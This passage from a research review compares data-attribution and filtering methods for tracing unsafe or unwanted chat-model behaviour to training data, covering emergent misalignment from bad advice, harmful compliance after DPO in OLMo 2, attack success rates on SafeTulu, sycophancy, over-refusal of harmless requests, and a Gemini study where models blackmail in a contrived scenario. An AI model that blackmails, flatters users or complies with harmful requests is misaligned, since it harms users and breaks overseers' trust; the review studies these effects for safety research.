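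They then removed whole groups of documents instead of individual ones. Concept Influence again changed the evil score more than ordinary influence functions did, especially when they removed between 25% and 80% of the data. When they removed more than 50%, it also identified harmful documents more accurately, which may explain its advantage in that range.

### Selecting safe examples from OpenAssistant

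Kowal and colleagues also tried these methods on OpenAssistant Conversations, a collection of more than 10,000 human-written conversation trees, about 2–3% of which is toxic data. They fine-tuned the base version of Qwen2-7B on the English part because the newer Qwen2.5 could already follow instructions well. Training on the full dataset raised the model's score on MTBench, a test of multi-turn conversation, from 38 to 67, and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3.

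They then trained on only the examples that each method ranked as safest. The vector filter did best. The model trained on its safest 5% of the data matched the MTBench score of 67 from training on the full dataset, and had an evil score of 0.8. Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions once the selection exceeded 10% of the data. It did slightly worse when the selection was very small, though that difference was within the error bars.

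Some of the improvement in safety probably comes from training on less data, since the evil score generally rose with the amount used. Comparing methods at the same share of the data avoids this problem, but the full dataset raised the evil score by only 1.8 points out of 100, so the methods had little room to differ. The task is also easier than removing every toxic example, because when 5% of the data is enough for full performance, a method needs to find only a small group of safe conversations and can misjudge many of the others.

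### How much gradients add

The results of these studies seem to conflict on the value of gradients. Paulo and colleagues found that gradient-based rankings clearly beat a content classifier on data made up entirely of bad advice. Kowal and colleagues found that scores without parameter gradients often did as well as ordinary influence functions. The studies are not fully independent, since Paulo and Jaburi worked on both.

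Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. WildGuard uses no information about the model that will be trained, whereas a projection uses that model's activations. Both studies are consistent with the idea that information from the model improves a ranking, and that gradients are only one source of it. *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence for this. Removing training samples close to toxic features inside the model reduced misalignment by 34.5%, which was much better than random removal and also better than filtering with an LLM judge.

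The two studies also used different data. Kowal and colleagues' datasets are half harmless, so a projection can do well just by separating the two halves. Neither study tested projections on a dataset containing only bad advice, where the projections would have to predict which harmful documents matter most.

Ordinary influence functions may have looked weaker in Kowal and colleagues' tests because of the measurement function used. Kowal and colleagues averaged the gradients of the responses that scored highest for the trait, so the influence scores also reflected the topics and wording of those responses. Paulo and colleagues avoided much of this by contrasting better and worse responses to the same prompt. A concept direction contains a similar contrast, between responses with and without the trait, so Concept Influence may owe some of its advantage to this contrast rather than to measuring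 influence inside the model. Testing both measurement functions on the same data would show how much of the advantage comes from the contrast.

The two studies also measured different things. Paulo and colleagues report the share of responses that Qwen 3 32B rated as misaligned, while Kowal and colleagues report the average score an OpenAI model gave responses for a particular trait. For example, a response that tells someone to throw water on burning oil is badly misaligned but may not sound evil. A five-point change in one study is therefore not equivalent to a five-point change in the other.

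*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that measured misalignment depends on the judge and the scoring threshold and is hard to distinguish from a general loss of ability. Paulo and colleagues partly address this concern. Their judge's scores correlated at about 0.9 with those of GPT-4.1-mini, and their main results held with slightly different thresholds and with average scores.

Kowal and colleagues recommend projections when the training data resembles the behavior, and gradients when the two are very different. Developers can also use projections before any fine-tuning. Paulo and colleagues computed their gradients on a model that had already trained on the bad advice, so a developer using their method must first produce a misaligned model.

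## Tests on harmful responses in ordinary post-training data

Researchers built the bad-advice datasets to cause harm, so they knew roughly where to look for the cause. The cause is harder to find when developers train a chat model on hundreds of thousands of examples meant to make it helpful and it becomes less safe. The harm was not intended, and it may not come from any small group of documents.

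### Harmful compliance after preference training

Xiao and Aranguri, working with Goodfire, studied such a case in OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2. Ai2 publishes its preference data, training recipes and intermediate checkpoints, so outsiders can change one stage of training and compare the result with the official model (Ai2, 2026).

OLMo 2 went through supervised fine-tuning and then DPO. The supervised checkpoint refused certain harmful requests. After DPO, the model often complied with the same requests if they included a formatting instruction, such as a length limit, but still refused them otherwise. The effect was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter version.

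Ai2's method for making the preference pairs suggests how this could happen by accident. Several models from a pool of 20 answered each prompt, and GPT-4o graded the answers against a rubric. The best answer became the accepted response, and one of the others was picked at random as the rejected response. If GPT-4o scored a compliant answer above a refusal, the pair trained the model to comply.

To find such pairs, Xiao and Aranguri use the probe described earlier, which matches two kinds of vector. Let a(x, y) be the supervised checkpoint's activations at one layer for prompt x and response y, averaged over tokens. For a test request x, the behavior difference vector is

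b(x) = a(x, y_DPO) − a(x, y_SFT)

where y_DPO is the response of the model after DPO and y_SFT is the response of the supervised checkpoint. For training pair i, with accepted response yᵢ⁺ and rejected response yᵢ⁻, the datapoint difference vector is

dᵢ = a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)

The probe is the average of b(x) over the 150 requests. Its cosine with dᵢ is high if the accepted response differs from the rejected one in much the same way as the model's answers after DPO differ from its answers before.

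Xiao and Aranguri selected the 150 requests from 8,000 generated ones. They kept a request only if the judge found toxicity in the DPO model's answer with the formatting instruction, but none in its answer without the instruction or in the supervised checkpoint's answers with or without it. They also added the probe to the supervised checkpoint's activations. This made the checkpoint comply with many more harmful requests that had a formatting instruction and barely affected the others, so the probe seems to capture this particular behavior.

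In many of the top-ranked pairs, the prompt asked for crude, sexual or insulting writing, and the accepted response complied while the rejected one refused. The bottom-ranked pairs showed the reverse, so the dataset included examples favoring both compliance and refusal. *Where do LLM values come from*, which applies the same method to OLMo 3, points out that every behavior has a highest-ranked training example, and that a ranking does not explain why the opposing examples failed to override it. The top-ranked pairs seem to be a plausible cause, but this can be tested only by retraining.

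### Deleting pairs, swapping labels and dropping source models

Xiao and Aranguri deleted up to 30,000 of the 378,000 pairs and reran DPO from the supervised checkpoint after each deletion. They then sampled 100 responses to each of 120 harmful requests with formatting instructions, taken from real users' conversations, and had GPT-5-mini judge the responses. If the spread between prompts is as assumed earlier, using 120 prompts gives a standard error of about 2.7 points.

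Deleting the 30,000 pairs that the probe ranked highest lowered the rate of harmful responses by 63% in relative terms. These pairs made up 8% of the data, so deleting them would have lowered the rate by only about 8% if every pair contributed equally. When Paulo and colleagues deleted the most influential 20% of the bad career advice, the misalignment rate fell by only about 11%, also in relative terms.

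At that budget, the probe outperformed both the toxicity judge and a version of LESS adapted to DPO, but at the smallest budget both outperformed the probe. This may be because the first few thousand pairs the probe picks are so similar to one another that the remaining pairs still train the model toward the same behavior.

Xiao and Aranguri also retrained after deleting equal numbers of random pairs. However, the 63% figure is relative to the model trained on all the data, so it does not measure the advantage of deleting the selected pairs over deleting random ones.

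They next kept the 30,000 pairs but swapped the accepted and rejected responses, which lowered the rate by 78%. The DPO loss shows why swapping is the stronger intervention. Let m be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the accepted response relative to the rejected one. The loss is −log σ(βm), where σ is the logistic function and β is a constant, and its gradient is

−β σ(−βm) ∇m

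Swapping the labels replaces m with −m, which changes the gradient to

+β σ(βm) ∇m

At the start of DPO, m is 0, so the gradients for the original and swapped pairs are equal and opposite. Deleting a pair removes its gradient, while swapping reverses it, so to first order swapping should have twice the effect of deletion. That was not possible here because the rate cannot fall by more than 100%.

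The 63% from deletion is better evidence than the swapping result that the original pairs mattered. The swapped pairs train the model to refuse, so they might lower the rate even if the original pairs had nothing to do with the problem.

The largest reduction, 84%, came from dropping four of the 20 source models. For each ranking method, Xiao and Aranguri calculated what share of each source model's accepted responses belonged to the 3,000 top-ranked pairs. They then deleted every pair in which either response came from one of the four models with the highest shares. These four models were different for each method. The 84% reduction came from using a variant of the probe that scores a pair by its closest match to any one of the 150 requests instead of by its match to their average.

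This reduction is hard to compare with the 63%. If the 20 models appeared equally often, dropping four of them would delete about 37% of the pairs, or 140,000, nearly five times the largest budget in the other tests. The 84% is also somewhat optimistic because it is the best of several results on the same 120 prompts. Still, dropping source models is a practical rule for later datasets, because a developer can do it without scoring any new data from those models.

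Deletion did not noticeably affect scores on grade-school math or instruction following, while swapping slightly lowered the math score. The main text of Goodfire's post reports no harm from deletion on XSTest, which tests whether a model refuses harmless requests. But according to its appendix, deletion and swapping both slightly increased such refusals. Some of the drop in harmful responses may therefore come from the model refusing slightly more requests of all kinds.

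Scoring the whole dataset with the probe took 12 GPU-hours, or about $30, compared with $320 for LESS and $500 for the judge. These figures exclude the cost of finding the 150 requests that the probe and LESS both used, which ranking with the judge doesn't require. To find them, Xiao and Aranguri sampled 100 responses from each of two checkpoints to two versions of each of 8,000 prompts, which made 3.2 million responses for the judge to score. At the price per score of the judge's ranking, which took 756,000 scores, this would cost about $2,100. The probe therefore saves money mainly if a developer already has examples of the behavior or wants to score several datasets.

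### Filtering a million supervised examples

A supervised dataset has no rejected responses to subtract, so a ranking is based on less information. Reddy and colleagues nevertheless lowered the rate of unsafe responses by filtering Tulu 3, a popular collection of 939,343 supervised examples.

They grouped 43,469 unsafe responses from a separate safety dataset into clusters, then scored each Tulu 3 example by how similar its gradient was to the gradients of those responses. To save compute, they used a 0.6-billion-parameter model, calculated gradients only for its last four transformer blocks and left out the curvature correction. Processing all of Tulu 3 took about an hour on eight GPUs. They then deleted the 20% of examples with the highest scores, about 188,000, and named the remaining dataset SafeTulu.

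For comparison, they deleted 20% at random, the 20% that an LLM judge rated least safe, and the 20% that ranked highest under the earlier gradient method of He, Xia and Henderson, which subtracts similarity to safe responses from similarity to unsafe ones. They fine-tuned four models on each dataset, with three seeds per condition. The main outcome is the attack success rate, the percentage of harmful requests for which an automated attack obtains a response that a classifier marks as unsafe. It resembles a behavior rate, except that the attack adapts the prompts to each model. The averages were:

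| Examples removed | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 38.0 | 48.3 | 11.7 |
| Random 20% | 52.0 | 40.0 | 48.0 | 9.7 |
| 20% by LLM judge | 47.3 | 39.0 | 46.3 | 8.7 |
| 20% by earlier gradient method | 46.3 | 35.3 | 49.0 | 9.3 |
| 20% by gradient similarity (SafeTulu) | 37.0 | 30.3 | 41.3 | 7.0 |

SafeTulu gave the lowest rate on every model. Its selection advantage was −15.0 points for Qwen, −9.7 for the small Llama, −6.7 for Olmo and −2.7 for the larger Llama. With three runs per condition, a difference has to reach about 2.8 standard errors to pass the usual 5% threshold. All the results pass except Olmo's, which is slightly short at 2.6. Reddy and colleagues report a reduction of up to 22%, which is the relative drop for Qwen compared with no removal. The drop is 29% compared with random removal.

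A second, multi-turn attack gave smaller differences. SafeTulu's rates were 2.7 to 6.0 points lower than those after random removal. None of these differences is convincing by itself, but all four go in the same direction.

The scores came from a small Qwen model but also worked for Llama and Olmo. In Paulo and colleagues' tests on bad advice, scores usually worked less well on models other than the one that produced them. Reddy and colleagues suggest that the loss of safety during ordinary fine-tuning is a more general effect than the link between narrow bad data and broad misalignment, and so depends less on the model.

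The removal budget mattered a great deal. For the small Llama, these were the attack success rates at each budget:

| Share removed | By LLM judge | By gradient similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0 | 38.0 |
| 5% | 36.3 | 35.0 |
| 10% | 35.0 | 33.7 |
| 20% | 39.0 | 30.3 |
| 40% | 43.0 | 39.0 |

Reddy and colleagues infer that each method eventually runs out of harmful examples and starts deleting ones that support safety. The deleted data is consistent with this. Even at the 20% removal budget, gradient similarity removed about 40% of two subsets that deal with harmful requests, and some of the deleted examples were plain refusals. Jiao and colleagues saw a similar mistake when LESS ranked refusals as if they were unsafe. The comparison across budgets does not include random removal at 40%, which would show how much of the rise comes simply from having less data.

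The earlier gradient method's poor result is surprising because subtracting similarity to safe responses should protect refusals. However, its earlier success came from training on the top-k examples, which shows only that those examples are enough to cause harm. *DataShield* (2026) also uses training tests, fine-tuning models on the 1,000 highest-ranked and 1,000 lowest-ranked examples from ordinary instruction datasets. Its top-ranked examples produced the highest attack success rates in most settings, but this does not show that deleting them from the full dataset would restore safety.

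In Reddy and colleagues' experiment, models trained on SafeTulu mostly scored close to the other models on math, coding, medical and knowledge tests. Refusals of harmless requests were less common than with no removal on three of the four models, but more common than after random removal on three of the four. For the small Llama, the refusal rate was 67.1% with SafeTulu and 61.6% after random removal. Part of SafeTulu's advantage over random removal on that model could therefore reflect a general tendency to refuse.

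The deleted examples outside the safety subsets rarely look dangerous. They include failed attempts to run code, simple programming tasks and arithmetic problems told as stories. Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct answers may reinforce a habit of immediate compliance, but they stress that the evidence is only correlational. A simple test would be to delete only the examples with failed code and then retrain the model.

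### Suppressing toxic text instead of deleting it

In pretraining data, a harmful passage may take up two sentences of a long and otherwise useful document. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) first tested removal on such data. They trained a 160-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of web text, used EK-FAC to rank the training examples by their influence on toxic completions, and retrained after deleting some of the examples. Deleting up to 10% of them lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half lowered it by 33% but raised perplexity by 21%.

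They then changed both the ranking and what they did with it. The new score uses the difference between the average gradients for toxic and non-toxic completions, which cancels the influence of common words and punctuation. It also applies to single tokens. The method gives priority to documents with many high-scoring tokens, includes the tokens next to them, and stops at 2% of all the tokens. If T is the set of selected tokens in a document, the training loss becomes

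−Σ_{j not in T} log p(xⱼ) + λ Σ_{j in T} log p(xⱼ)

where p(xⱼ) is the probability that the model gives to token j after reading the tokens before it. The first sum is the usual loss. The second has the opposite sign, so training makes the selected tokens less probable.

Coalson and colleagues compared this method with two content filters that delete documents and replace them with clean text. One looks for banned words. The other uses a toxicity classifier, and since the same classifier also scores the final models, the comparison favors that filter. For each test prompt, they sampled 25 short completions and recorded whether at least one was toxic. These are the percentages of prompts for which that happened:

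| Training | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 56.0 | 59.1 | 59.3 |
| Banned-word filter | 39.0 | 44.8 | 42.2 |
| Toxicity classifier filter | 30.4 | 35.7 | 35.0 |
| IF-Guide | 5.4 | 6.5 | 8.5 |

These numbers are much higher than the same models' behavior rates would be, because a prompt counts if even one of its 25 completions is toxic. If every prompt had the same chance of a toxic completion, 59.1% would correspond to a behavior rate of 3.5%, and 6.5% to a rate of 0.3%.

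IF-Guide also did better on subtle toxicity such as stereotyping, as scored by a different classifier. For Pythia 1B, the rate was 56% without filtering, 41% with the toxicity classifier filter and 23% with IF-Guide. However, IF-Guide made the models less fluent, raising perplexity from 18.7 to 22.2 for Pythia 1B and from 17.8 to 23.0 for Llama. The content filters left perplexity almost unchanged.

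IF-Guide trains against the text it targets, while the filters only delete theirs, so the large gap between them does not show that influence scores choose better targets. Penalizing the tokens that a toxicity classifier flags would separate the effect of the targets from that of the stronger intervention. Like swapping preference labels, the penalty also teaches the model something new. Coalson and colleagues found a direction in the IF-Guide model's activations that separates toxic from non-toxic prompts. When they subtracted a large enough multiple of it, the model produced toxic completions for every prompt. They take this as evidence that the model had learned to suppress toxicity, rather than never having learned it.

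### What the successful tests have in common

Each method's target was close to examples that researchers could identify. The pairs that Xiao and Aranguri deleted often showed a model complying with a harmful request, which is almost the behavior they were measuring. Similarly, Goodfire's later *Predictive Data Debugging* traces a loss of safety to pairs in Dolci, the preference data for OLMo 3, in which the accepted response goes along with a harmful request set in a fictional world. SafeTulu fits this description only partly. The examples in its reference set were explicitly unsafe, but many of the deleted examples were ordinary code and math.

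Sometimes there are no obvious documents to delete. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that OLMo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during DPO. In nearly half of the preference pairs, a large model wrote the accepted response and a much smaller model wrote the rejected one. Training on only these pairs produced more sycophantic agreement than training on only the pairs judged by a GPT model. If neutral pairs can transfer the behavior, as claimed in the title, a search for sycophantic examples may miss the cause.

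The effective deletions were also large. Xiao and Aranguri removed 30,000 pairs, and Reddy and colleagues removed about 188,000 examples. A few hundred documents can be a meaningful share of a bad-advice dataset but are less than 0.1% of Tulu 3. But deleting a large number of examples is not enough by itself. Deleting 10% of a supervised dataset left most of the habits studied in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* unchanged, and the benefit of deleting 20% of Tulu 3 disappeared when 40% was deleted.

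The results also depend on the starting checkpoint. The supervised version of OLMo 2 already refused the harmful requests, so weakening the effect of DPO restored most of the refusals. Coalson and colleagues retrained from scratch, so their models had no earlier behavior to return to. Reddy and colleagues compare only fine-tuned models, so their results don't show how much of the attack success rate came from Tulu 3.

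In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used a text search to delete preference pairs containing a particular kind of objectionable fan fiction, but DPO still tended to make the model more willing to write it. The supervised data from the previous stage contained many more such examples. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that other preference pairs, perhaps ones that reward fiction in general, strengthened what the model had already learned from that data.

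Bhalla and colleagues also compared data filtering with reward shaping, which subtracts a multiple of a concept's score from the reward during preference training. Across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, DPO had reduced refusals of harmful requests. Reward shaping was the most consistent way to increase these refusals without also increasing refusals of harmless requests. They explain that filtering can only prevent the model from learning a behavior from the data, while a stronger shaping term can make the model refuse harmful requests more often than it did before DPO.

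Measuring the behavior at the starting checkpoint before scoring any documents is therefore worthwhile. If the rate is 30% there and 40% after the next stage of training, deleting the documents that raised it should lower it by only about ten points. Getting it much below 30% would require the remaining data to teach the opposite behavior, or a change to an earlier stage.

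## Broad assistant habits that removal did not change

In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee chose seven ordinary habits of a chat model and tried to delete the training documents behind each one. For every habit except refusal, removing the top-ranked documents generally did no better than removing random ones, although they had at first thought that removing 5% or 10% of the data would be enough. The favored explanation is that the starting checkpoint already had these habits.

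### A small copy of OLMo's fine-tuning

Between pretraining and fine-tuning, OLMo 3 7B goes through "mid-training" on 100 billion tokens that emphasize math, code, instructions and worked reasoning. Rosser and Lee started from the mid-trained checkpoint. Repeating the full supervised fine-tuning for every deletion would have taken too much compute, so they trained a LoRA adapter on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample with the same mix of categories as the full dataset.

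They looked for habits that separated the mid-trained model from the fine-tuned one and settled on these:

- using bold type and other formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- referring to ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning liberal on political questions
- favoring the Chinese government's positions
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing potentially harmful requests and redirecting the user

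For each habit they wrote 100 questions and a rubric, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the model's answers.

They ranked the training documents in four ways. One was EK-FAC. Another was a probe. A larger OLMo model wrote responses meant to score very high or very low on the rubric, and a logistic regression learned to separate their activations. The activation method compares the model before and after fine-tuning. If Δh(x) is the change in the average activations on text x, a document's score is

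v̂ᵀ Δh(x)

where v̂ is the average of Δh over questions that bring out the habit, scaled to length 1. A document ranks high if fine-tuning shifted the activations on it in the same direction as on those questions.

The last ranking came from an LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, which scored every document from −5 to 5. It was prompted to look for indirect influence through patterns such as deference and hedging, ignore the document's topic, and give most ordinary answers a 0. Those instructions suit some of the seven habits better than others, since deference, for example, has little to do with bold type.

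### Removing 10% and 25% of the documents

Rosser and Lee deleted the top 10% of each ranking, about 2,500 documents, and retrained from the mid-trained checkpoint. They repeated this with the top 25% and ran random-removal controls at both sizes. At 10%, no ranking reduced any habit except refusal more than random removal did, with one apparent exception. Removing the probe's top documents for ethical frameworks produced a large drop in that habit, but the retrained model also scored like the mid-trained model on all the other habits. That run had failed to turn the model into an assistant, and removal tests have to check for this kind of general damage.

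Removing 2,500 of the 25,000 documents did not change how often the model told users that their feelings are valid. About 50 documents (0.2%) contain "valid" together with a word like "feelings" or "concern", so the removed set was 50 times as large as the set with that wording. About 1.2% of the documents contain the word "feeling" at all.

This result would be stronger if Rosser and Lee had reported how many of those 50 documents each ranking deleted. A keyword search could remove all 50 and every other document that mentions feelings, about 300 in total. If the habit persisted after that removal, the explicit examples could not be necessary for it.

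For both-sides framing, the researchers also filtered the data sequentially using the judge's ranking and compared this with random removal. The habit weakened as the dataset shrank, but it made no visible difference which documents were removed. The decline was similar under both methods, and the judge's ranking never did better than random removal.

### A control with risky financial advice

A null result means little if the rankings can't identify the documents that cause a behavior. To test whether they can, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 ordinary conversations, which do not. For each ranking, they deleted half of the mixture according to that ranking, retrained the model, and sampled 100 responses to each of eight questions.

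| Documents removed | Misalignment rate | Share of bad documents caught | Selection advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.7% | | |
| Random half | 13.9% | 50.3% | |
| Top half by EK-FAC | 12.2% | 70.8% | −1.8 points |
| Top half by activation method | 6.1% | 67.6% | −7.8 points |
| Top half by probe | 2.7% | 76.4% | −11.3 points |
| Top half by LLM judge | 0.0% | 97.3% | −13.9 points |
| All the financial advice | 0.0% | 100% | −13.9 points |

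The judge and the probe clearly work here. EK-FAC caught more of the bad documents than the activation method did, yet deleting the documents it selected left the misalignment rate twice as high. EK-FAC may have missed the advice that most affected the model, or the difference could be retraining noise. A six-point gap is large compared with the sampling error for 800 responses, but not compared with the variation between training runs, if that is the four points assumed earlier.

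EK-FAC had looked better when Paulo and colleagues tested it on a mixture of good and bad career advice, but they deleted only 20% of the documents. Here, the number of documents removed equaled the number of bad documents, which favors methods that detect bad documents accurately.

The control is also much easier than the main experiment. Half of the control's documents were bad, whereas only 0.2% of the documents in the main experiment had the telltale wording about feelings. The bad documents were also all about money, so a method could do well by recognizing the subject. A closer match would plant a few hundred examples of an invented habit among the 25,000 documents and then try to remove it with a 10% budget. The refusal results partly make up for the lack of such a test. With the same model, data and budgets, deleting top-ranked documents reduced refusal, and the probe and the judge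 worked best. The set-up can therefore detect a habit that depends on identifiable documents.

### Training on code, adding refusals back and removing bold type

Rosser and Lee next trained the mid-trained model on only the coding problems, and separately on only the reasoning and science problems. Habits unrelated to programming appeared anyway, including the liberal lean and both-sides framing. Bold type and validation of feelings were less common than after training on the full mixture, and refusals did not increase.

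That made refusal the natural candidate for an add-back test. Rosser and Lee took the 25% of documents that the judge or the probe ranked highest for refusal and added them to the coding-only training. Refusals returned, and became more common than in the model trained on everything except the top 10%. This is good evidence that adding those documents is enough to produce refusals. It is weaker evidence about the ranking, because they don't describe a matching run with random documents, and a random quarter of the data would also contain refusals.

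Bold type could be tested more directly because the asterisks that produce it are easy to find. Stripping them from the training documents that contained bold type did not reduce the share of answers with bold type.

Two further tests checked whether the mid-trained model already had the habits. A raw comparison is misleading because that model often fails to answer as an assistant. Only 14.5% of its responses were usable answers, compared with 49% for the small fine-tuned copy and 98% for the published fine-tuned model. Rosser and Lee therefore either began the mid-trained model's reasoning with "Okay, ", a common opening in its own reasoning, or counted only the usable answers. Either step brought its behavior closer to the fine-tuned model's, and for some habits the difference disappeared entirely.

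| Habit | Did targeted removal beat random removal? | Did training on code or reasoning alone produce it? | Did the two corrections close the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides, ethical frameworks, liberal lean, China-friendly answers | No | Yes | Wholly or mostly |
| Bold type | No | Yes, but less | Partly |
| Validating feelings | No | Yes, but less | Partly |
| Refusal | Yes | No | Partly at most, and "Okay" alone had no effect |

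In the other test, Rosser and Lee cut off the published model's responses just before a habit appeared and had both the mid-trained and fine-tuned models continue them. The mid-trained model showed most of the habits much as the fine-tuned model did. The exceptions were validating feelings and refusing, and Rosser and Lee conclude that fine-tuning taught those two habits.

### Habits that fine-tuning only brings out

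The researchers' preferred explanation is that mid-training had already given the model one or more assistant personas, each with a set of habits. Fine-tuning makes the model adopt such a persona, with all its habits, more consistently. Almost any assistant-style data, including coding problems, would then have this effect, and no small set of documents would be responsible for it.

The prefilling results support this most directly, since a model cannot learn a political lean from one word of reasoning. OLMo's training history also makes it plausible, because the mid-training mix already contained Tulu 3, an instruction dataset that Ai2 later reused in the fine-tuning data. In a comment on the post, Kyle O'Brien of the research lab Geodesic said he had the impression that a meaningful amount of the mid-training data resembles the final fine-tuning mix.

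Rosser and Lee tried to avoid this problem by starting from the checkpoint before mid-training. That model gave usable answers only 0.6% of the time, and "Okay" did not help. After four times as much fine-tuning as before, it behaved as a coherent assistant with mostly the same habits. They repeated the removal test for both-sides framing and validation of feelings. Removal worked somewhat better than it had after mid-training, especially for validation at the 10% budget. Coding-only training also reproduced the full set of habits less well.

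One would expect both changes if mid-training had supplied part of the habits. But the evidence is mixed, because filtering still worked less well than Rosser and Lee expected on a model with no assistant behavior to bring out. Ordinary web text may also contain assistant personas. Rosser and Lee also note that models with weaker habits often scored lower as assistants, so some of the apparent success may again reflect general damage to the model.

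Validation of feelings fits this explanation worst. Their tests indicate that fine-tuning teaches it, yet filtering after mid-training did not remove it. Separate measurements in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) support the claim that fine-tuning teaches it. The study used thousands of requests for advice to test three families of open models, including OLMo 3 7B, after each stage of training. For the base models, it also calculated rates from coherent responses alone. Emotional validation jumped at supervised fine-tuning in every family, but accepting the assumptions in a user's question, another form of flattery, was already common in the base models. A model can therefore learn one part of a broad trait during fine-tuning and already have another part before it.

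Correlated habits also appear in preference training. Bhalla and colleagues tried to prevent four undesirable behaviors in Llama 3.1 8B, including sycophantic answers to physics questions. Even their best intervention only partly reversed the change from training, and the improvement was statistically reliable for just one behavior, inventing links to sensitive resources. They suggest that such behaviors are entangled with broader features of the responses.

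### A cause spread over many documents

Rosser and Lee also consider the explanation that fine-tuning does teach the habits, but through weak signals in nearly all the data. Every coding answer might push the model slightly toward a certain tone, and the tone might come with a liberal lean. Deleting any 10% of the data would then remove about 10% of the signal. If the remaining data is more than enough to teach the habits, even that loss would have no visible effect, because of the redundancy described earlier.

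Coding-only training cannot distinguish between the two explanations, since both predict that the habits will appear. A better test would keep the same prompts but use responses from a model without the habit. If the habit still appears after training, the checkpoint probably had it already, and if it disappears, the model had learned it from the original responses.

Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* reports an experiment of this kind on Gemini 3 Flash. Its interpretability team studied three traits: date confusion (doubting that the year is really 2026), a tendency to blackmail someone in a contrived scenario, and negative emotion after users repeatedly tell the model that it is wrong. The team fine-tuned the model on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's data, using either responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro or the original responses, which came from two other models.

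Date confusion and blackmail persisted with Gemini's responses but not with the original ones. Responses from two other models produced the same pattern, so these traits were not fixed before fine-tuning. Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the prompts changed, regardless of where the responses came from.

The team then looked for the responsible prompts. In 734 of the 10,000 cases, one of the two responses mentioned a date. Using Gemini's responses for those prompts alone produced date confusion. Using the original responses for those prompts, and Gemini's for all the others, removed it. But when the team dropped the same prompts from the Gemini data, date confusion hardly changed. The team found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 role-play prompts.

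A removal test can show no effect even when the fine-tuning responses cause the behavior and the researchers have found the relevant prompts. Google DeepMind suggests that related behavior in the remaining examples "leaks in" and makes up for what was removed. An essay about cooking that expresses no doubt about the date may still convey something about the kind of model that wrote it.

The swap probably exaggerates how much the 734 Gemini responses contributed, though. As with reversed preference labels, the replacements teach the opposite of the trait, and Google DeepMind acknowledges that a swap changes the model more than a deletion does. The team also mixed the two sets of responses at random in different proportions. Date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share, which is consistent with many responses each contributing a little. Blackmail emerged with less Gemini data, and its rate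 varied more. In one run, using Gemini's responses to just 89 prompts involving refusals increased blackmail.

Nobody has swapped the responses for the seven OLMo habits. In the comments on the *Data filtering* post, one of its authors said they liked this approach and found the persona account of their own results reasonable. They were replying to a commenter who had proposed that the features that evoke a persona are scattered through the text in ways people cannot interpret. The commenter cited an earlier experiment on "phantom transfer", in which a preference for Catholicism survived the removal of every suspicious-looking sample. The author was less sure about that case. They suspected that an expert on Catholicism would notice a slight slant in every document, so the signal would be subtle but have an ordinary meaning.

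### Wrong rankings and noisy measurements

A better ranking might still have worked. The control and the success with refusal show that the rankings can identify a separable cause, but not that they can order 25,000 ordinary documents by small differences in effect. The judge's prompt seems particularly unsuited to that, because the judge gives most documents the same score. Rosser and Lee also removed only the top-ranked documents. In Paulo and colleagues' tests on career advice, removing the bottom-ranked documents had the larger effect, so doing the same here might have revealed something that removing the top did not.

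However, the results of coding-only training seriously weaken this explanation for the four habits in the table's top row. Even with a perfect ranking, removal would have to delete enough coding examples to stop them from producing the habit, and enough reasoning examples as well, which may be impossible with a budget of 10% or 25%. A better ranking is more likely to matter for bold type and validation of feelings, because narrow training produced less of them.

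Noise also limits the conclusions. With 100 independent responses and a rate near 50%, the difference between two runs has a standard error of about 7 points. Retraining noise of 4 points per run raises it to about 9. Rosser and Lee do not state how many training runs each result represents. If each represents only one, they could easily have missed a selection advantage of 10 points on a single habit.

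The experiment would have been much less likely to miss a cause concentrated in a few documents. Fine-tuning raised the rate of bold type from 29% to 96%, so removing everything responsible should have lowered it by up to 67 points. If the results for the six resistant habits were independent, one ranking's average selection advantage across them would have a standard error of about 3.7 points, and a typical advantage of 10 points would probably have been visible. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a few documents causing these habits, but weak evidence against targeted removal having a modest effect.

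### Objections and limits

One commenter welcomed an experimental test of what they called "street knowledge" but called the title mildly misleading. An author replied that they associate "data filtering" with post-training, and agreed that the work has no bearing on pretraining. Filtering pretraining data might prevent a persona from forming, which filtering fine-tuning data cannot do. The title is also too broad for fine-tuning, because filtering removed emergent misalignment in the control, reduced refusal in the main experiment, and elsewhere made models safer after preference training.

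Another commenter challenged the result on bold type. In the commenter's quick replication with Claude, removing the bold formatting did help when it covered the right data. The commenter understood the original experiment to have removed it only from the coding examples. The mid-trained model also used bold type in 69% of its answers in the replication, compared with 29% in the original, perhaps because the questions were different. The commenter warned that the replication could be wrong in subtle ways and asked for the code. If 69% is closer to the truth, fine-tuning adds much less bold type than it seemed to, which would support the idea that the model already had the habit. But if removing the formatting works, the training documents still contribute to it.

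The test's small scale could have affected the results in either direction. The full dataset is about a hundred times larger, so it probably contains some 5,000 documents with the wording about valid feelings, and full fine-tuning might teach habits that a short LoRA run only brings out. Those habits could be easier to trace to particular documents, or harder to remove because so many more documents teach them. About half of the small copy's responses were unusable, so its scores partly measure how often it acted as an assistant at all. Rosser and Lee worked in a short research sprint, and retraining took most of the time and money. Repeating the test on two or three habits, with a dozen runs each and only usable answers counted, would reduce both the noise and the effect of unusable responses on the scores.

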